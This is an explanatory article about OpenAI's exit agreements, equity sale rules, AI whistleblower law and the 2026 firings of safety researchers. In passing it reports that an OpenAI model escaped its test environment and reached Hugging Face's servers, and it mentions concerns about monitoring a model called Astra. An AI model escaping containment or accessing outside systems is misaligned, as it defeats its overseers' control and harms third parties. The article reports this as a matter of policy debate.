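The judge turned the brief away because it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before her. Musk's case went to trial in 2026. Altman testified in May about his worries over Musk's attempts to gain more control of OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reports. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict was about Musk's claims, so it does not settle what Altman knew about the exit agreements.

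### What the release emails did

OpenAI did not send everyone the same promise. Former employees compared their emails in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, and the wording differed in ways that could matter:

- **Not enforcing the agreement.** Some people read that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". This covers every clause, including the duty to keep the agreement secret, but it only describes an intention, and a company can change its intentions.
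- **Releasing people from two clauses.** The former employee from 2017 read that OpenAI "is releasing" them from the nondisparagement and nonsolicitation clauses (the second is a promise not to poach staff or business). This is firmer but narrower, since it left the duty of secrecy in place.

OpenAI told Beth Barnes much the same as it had told the employee from 2017, and added that it did not intend to enforce similar provisions in other documents she had signed. She also noticed that the exit agreement required any change to be in writing and signed by both parties, a requirement that an email from OpenAI does not meet.

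OpenAI could have argued that the original contract was still in force, but it would have had a poor case against someone who criticised it after getting the email. Courts and arbitrators are often unwilling to let a company go back on a written assurance that somebody has relied on. A new agreement signed by both parties would have removed the doubt.

Mutual clauses, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the person leaving, stayed in force. There is a fair reason for this exception, since OpenAI would have remained bound if it had released only the other person, and cancelling both promises needs both sides to agree. Piper wrote in the same comments that Ilya Sutskever had a mutual agreement and that Anthropic's leaders probably did too. Jacob Hilton guessed that the exception covered the people who left to found Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other former senior staff.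 These people had worked closely with OpenAI's leadership, so the exception may have prevented some of the best-informed criticism.

### How many people OpenAI released

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted more than 500 people who may have signed and only five who had publicly reported being released. It suggested that OpenAI had probably not emailed everyone. It raised particular concern about former employees who had gone on to evaluate AI models or advise governments, since a secret promise not to criticise OpenAI would be a serious conflict of interest in those jobs.

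The figure of 500 came from an incomplete list of former staff, not a list of signatures, and the post removed three of the people it had singled out after they reported that they had never signed. The figure of five counts only people who had announced their release by the time of the post.

Piper argued in the comments that the release was wide. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before 23 May all later told her that OpenAI had released them, and they had nothing obvious in common that would have led OpenAI to select them. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and had not received an email, apart from those with mutual agreements. People who had signed before 2019 did not always get one, but in every case she knew of, they could get released by writing to human resources.

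Piper's sources had chosen to talk to a reporter, so they may not be typical. But she had also told people how to reach her anonymously, and no one reported still being bound. It would also have been foolish for OpenAI to announce a general release and then secretly withhold it from many people while reporters were watching. The public count may be low because, as one former employee pointed out, most people don't want to attach their names to a controversy, and many had no wish to criticise OpenAI anyway.

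The post's defenders were still puzzled that so few people in policy and evaluation jobs had spoken up, because those people had the most to gain from showing that they were free to speak. It is reasonable to want them to say so, but their silence is weak evidence that they were still bound. By April 2025 some former employees plainly felt free to criticise OpenAI. Kokotajlo, Hilton and Gretchen Krueger were among those who signed the brief accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit roots.

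### Who may sell OpenAI equity

Former employees saw at once that OpenAI could still control tender offers despite its promise not to cancel equity. In late May 2024 one of them emailed OpenAI to ask whether it would ever exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell at "fair market value". He had received no answer when CNBC published its article on 11 June.

The second question mattered because former employees had been required to report a fair market value of $0 for their units to the US tax authorities each time they received a grant. Some asked OpenAI whether it could use that figure to buy them out for nothing.

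On exclusion from share sales, a spokesperson told CNBC that "all eligible current and former employees" had been offered the same price in the past, regardless of where they worked or "what they signed at departure". OpenAI's answer to Vox in May had mentioned only where people worked. But OpenAI decided who was eligible, and offering the same price did not guarantee everyone an equal chance to sell. Its departure papers also required sellers to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI".

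OpenAI had held three rounds of tender offers by then, starting in mid-2021. It changed the rules later in June, as CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported.

| Rule | Earlier practice | Policy from June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most that one person could sell | $10 million for current staff and $2 million for former staff, in at least two tender offers | The same limit for both |
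| Former staff working for competitors | Outside the official tender offer, through separate sales to OpenAI or approved investors | Same treatment as other former staff |
| Forced sale at fair market value | Allowed at any time | OpenAI will not enforce it and will revise the documents |
| Priority | Former staff usually sold months after current staff | Current staff come first if there are too few buyers |

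OpenAI had said it kept competitors' employees apart because the law required it to share certain information with everyone in the same tender offer, and in the past this had included unannounced details of its deals with Microsoft. The concern was real, but evidently not serious enough to stop OpenAI from dropping the rule within weeks.

The priority for current staff could still hurt former staff. Suppose investors agree to buy $100 million of equity, current staff want to sell $90 million and former staff want to sell $40 million. Former staff could then sell $10 million, a quarter of what they wanted.

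The new policy made exclusion less likely, but the holding-company agreement still let OpenAI exclude people, and a company can change a policy more easily than a contract. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but was far from the only private company to keep this kind of discretion.

Five U.S. senators cited Vox's reporting in a letter to Altman that July. They asked whether OpenAI would remove other provisions that it could use to punish critics, including the power to keep people out of tender offers. Kwon replied for the company that it would not enforce nondisparagement agreements except in specific cases, as NDTV reported. On tender offers, he only repeated that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so. He did not say that it would never exclude people for criticising it. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator,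 separately asked OpenAI for copies of its revised agreements.

OpenAI later loosened its rules on selling equity. When it held a tender offer that December, Fortune (2024) noted that the looser rules might let even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sell any OpenAI equity he still had. Current and former employees may now also donate their equity to charity, according to Field in *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*. OpenAI's earlier refusal to let people give equity away had frustrated Barnes and others for years.

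OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left former employees holding something closer to ordinary shares, but gave them no open market to sell in, and private companies often control sales of ordinary shares too. Two months later, OpenAI stopped making new employees wait before their equity began to vest, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reported. The wait had been a year until April 2025, then six months. Even people who leave within weeks may now own equity, so OpenAI's rules on selling it affect more former employees.

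In 2026 current and former employees sold about $7 billion of shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. OpenAI bought the shares itself instead of bringing in outside investors, so employees depended on it for both the money and permission to sell. It had filed confidentially in June for a possible stock market listing but was reportedly considering a delay. A listing would let former employees sell to anyone, which would make exclusion from tender offers a much weaker threat.

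## What an employee weighing disclosure has to consider

OpenAI's 2024 promises covered criticism and vested equity. They do not permit anyone to disclose confidential information, and they do not stop OpenAI from firing an employee who does. Anyone at an AI company who is considering a disclosure needs to know what kind of information it is, who would receive it, what they have signed and what their employer could do in response.

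### The 2024 leak

The former employees who went to Vox had about the safest kind of material to leak. Most of it was their own contracts and letters, which would not have helped anyone copy a model or break into a server.

Model details and security information are different, because an employee knows them only through the job and a leak could do lasting harm. American trade-secret law can let a company sue over their disclosure even if the employee never signed a confidentiality agreement, and stealing them can be a federal crime. Internal incident reports often describe a safety failure alongside the layout of the systems involved, but someone who wants to report the failure can usually leave out the layout.

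Giving the material to a reporter created more risk than its contents did, because the law does little to protect people who talk to the press. The sources had also accepted confidentiality terms when they joined OpenAI, and some may have agreed to the nondisclosure clause in the exit agreement.

OpenAI could sue former employees or try to take their equity. A current employee could also lose their salary and unvested equity, because California employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal.

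### Putting things in writing

Former employees produced much of the evidence in 2024 by handling their departures carefully. Some kept their dealings with human resources in email and named the clauses they rejected, and at least one hired a lawyer. OpenAI's replies became part of the record, including its switch to the tender-offer threat.

The same habits help someone who is still employed. After a conversation about a safety concern, an employee can email the manager a short summary and ask for corrections. This is safer than recording it secretly, which is generally a crime in California if the conversation is confidential.

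Employees who want a record of their concern can normally keep their own contracts and letters, but forwarding internal research to a personal account may break company policy and give the employer a reason unrelated to their concern to fire them. A lawyer can advise on what to keep, and conversations with a lawyer are privileged.

### Why people stay quiet without a ban on criticism

In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Beth Barnes gave three reasons why AI company staff stay silent: confidentiality agreements, informal retaliation and the wish to remain neutral experts. Removing a nondisparagement clause doesn't eliminate any of these reasons.

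Informal retaliation is hard to prove because it needs no contract. A company can stop inviting a critic to meetings or cooperating with the critic's new employer, leaving no document for a reporter to publish. People may also stay quiet because they want to look neutral, which isn't necessarily a problem the company caused. Someone who evaluates AI models or advises a government may reasonably think they will have more influence if neither side regards them as a campaigner, but the public still hears less from people who know a lot.

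### What followed the Vox articles

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reproduces the letter in full.

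The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- They would not ban criticism about risk, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
- They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would let staff discuss risks in public as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

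The last principle went furthest, although the signatories accepted that people should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A company hotline meets only part of the second principle, because the signatories also wanted a way to raise concerns with people outside the company.

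In July 2024, whistleblowers sent a letter of complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC and required staff to get the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities. The exit agreement Vox published did let people give information to government agencies, so some of these allegations probably concerned other agreements or earlier versions.

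Companies also changed their policies. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. An Anthropic co-founder wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that some of the company's severance agreements had included nondisparagement clauses. The co-founder said Anthropic was removing them from its standard agreements and would not enforce old ones against people raising safety concerns. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy added that no such clause would prevent people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. But a year after the Vox articles, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Outsiders therefore could not check whether staff at the others had good protections.

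### How legal protection depends on the recipient

A disclosure is protected if the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it. For an AI company employee in California, protection depends heavily on who receives the information.

| Recipient | Main protection in late 2026 | What the disclosure must be about |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators and police | California's general whistleblower law, SB 53 and SEC rules | Suspected lawbreaking, or a catastrophic danger for staff whom SB 53 covers |
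| Managers and internal investigators | California's general whistleblower law and SB 53 | The same, except that SEC rules add little |
| Outside safety groups | Labour law | Working conditions |
| The press | Labour law | Working conditions |

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report to regulators or police if they have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of law, even if they turn out to be wrong. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. The law may not protect AI staff who report a dangerous decision, because the decision may be legal.

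SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, partly fills that gap. It took effect in January 2026 and covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with power to act. An employee can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee can also report a violation of SB 53. The second ground may be more useful, because the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and an employee who believes the company is breaking its framework can report that without having to show a catastrophic risk.

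SB 53's whistleblower provisions cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across a problem has to rely on the general law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

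In 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and reached the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had predicted this and warned the government. That seems right. The danger was real, but nobody had broken a law before the escape, and a break-in at a software company might not have seemed serious enough to be a catastrophe under SB 53.

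States mostly protect only reports of legal violations, but Sayidali and colleagues identify New York as the exception, with broader protection. In September 2026, its attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe as well as illegal practices, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made people give up whistleblower awards. The rule covers reports about a safety problem only if the problem also involves a possible securities violation, for example because the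 company misled investors about it.

Federal trade-secret law also allows a person to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This exception does not cover disclosure to a reporter.

**Managers and internal investigators.** Reporting a problem internally is the option least likely to breach a confidentiality agreement, and SB 53 requires large developers to offer covered staff an anonymous channel. But a signed complaint identifies the employee to the employer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024 for allegedly leaking, had earlier sent board members a memo criticising the company's security. He says OpenAI told him that it fired him rather than warning him because of the memo, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI told Business Insider that his internal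 concerns did not lead to his departure. Even if Aschenbrenner is right, California's general whistleblower law might not have helped him, because weak security is not necessarily illegal.

Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar dispute from January 2026. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

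Federal labour law protects employees, but not supervisors, who act together over pay and working conditions, and this can include talking to reporters. California also forbids employers to make staff promise not to disclose working conditions, though trade secrets stay confidential. Employees who jointly complained about the 2024 exit terms would have had a decent claim to protection. The claim would be poor for a researcher who acted alone in telling a newspaper about a model's dangerous abilities.

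Sharing opinions publicly is much safer than sharing documents. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, partly over the Hugging Face break-in, gave dire public warnings that caught lawmakers' attention. A former employee not bound by a nondisparagement clause can give such warnings without revealing anything confidential.

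### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. The Senate text lists six sponsors, three from each party. Federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues say courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration, as OpenAI's exit agreement did.

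Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in the Senate in May 2025, and Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill in the House. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. This gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress usually passes the defence bill. In mid-October the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, was still asking supporters to press Congress to pass the Act. Employees can't rely on its protections until it becomes law.

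Even then, the bill would not protect everyone who goes public. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to protect some public disclosures and to add a ban, modelled on Rule 21F-17, on contracts that obstruct reporting. They also worry that the original bill leaves out outside evaluators whom companies hire to test their models. The European Union already protects some public disclosures, including when earlier reports brought no proper response or when the public is in imminent danger.

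### The dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had given two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, six days to examine the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The three said that Wang, a programme manager, coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier AI development so that safety work can catch up.

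OpenAI said the employees it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. Early reports said they had shared it with an outside safety group, and Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote that the company seemed to be "firing whistleblowers".

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, wrote in a post quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) that California whistleblower law covers disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He added that this did not make the dismissals right, and he withheld judgment until more facts came out.

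On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied leaking concerns about the company's ability to monitor its new Astra model to The Information, which had published an article on the subject, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also urged OpenAI to keep working with outside auditors and said their dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak. Each of them described a different explanation from the company:

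- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR. It gave him no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
- **Balesni** said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies sharing any and calls the dismissals "pretextual". The letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).
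- **Wang** said OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting work, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it but they had not done so.

OpenAI denied that it had fired them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once. It also gave NPR an internal memo dated the day before the letter became public. In the memo, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

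Neither side's account can be checked without the details, which OpenAI had not published by 9 October. The company may have good reasons to withhold them, since publication could expose private personnel matters or the sensitive information itself. But it apparently didn't give Korbak the details privately either, and he can't rebut the charge without knowing what he is accused of sharing. Wang's reported explanation covers why she still had access to the inbox, but not whether she used it after she stopped needing it.

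OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling of information "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group. That suggests some of it did involve such work, which fits what Korbak and Balesni say they heard. It is also possible that the three broke real rules but that OpenAI would have been more forgiving of less troublesome employees. California's general whistleblower law addresses such mixed motives, but only for people who made a protected disclosure. Korbak and Balesni describe ordinary contact with outside researchers, not a report of wrongdoing to the authorities.

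For an employee whose job includes talking to outside evaluators, the company's permission matters more than whistleblower law. The employee would do well to get that permission in writing, with a list of what may be shared and who has to approve exceptions. An employee who thinks the company is hiding a violation should go to an agency instead. The obvious candidates at the start of October 2026 were California's attorney general, who had just subpoenaed OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents, and the Federal Trade Commission, which had opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

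### Subpoenas for critics' messages

A source can also be exposed through the person they talked to. In 2025 OpenAI used its legal fight with Elon Musk to subpoena several nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote in October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for his private messages with former OpenAI employees and others. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, described a similar demand covering his contacts with former employees and journalists.

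Jason Kwon defended the subpoenas by saying OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind the criticism. Encode had supported part of Musk's case in court, so it was reasonable to ask about its funding. Demanding messages with former employees is much harder to justify on that ground. Calvin said he had refused to hand over the documents and that Musk did not fund Encode.

Advocacy groups may not have the protection that shield laws give reporters. If a former employee messages a campaigner about OpenAI, the company's lawyers might one day ask to read the conversation.
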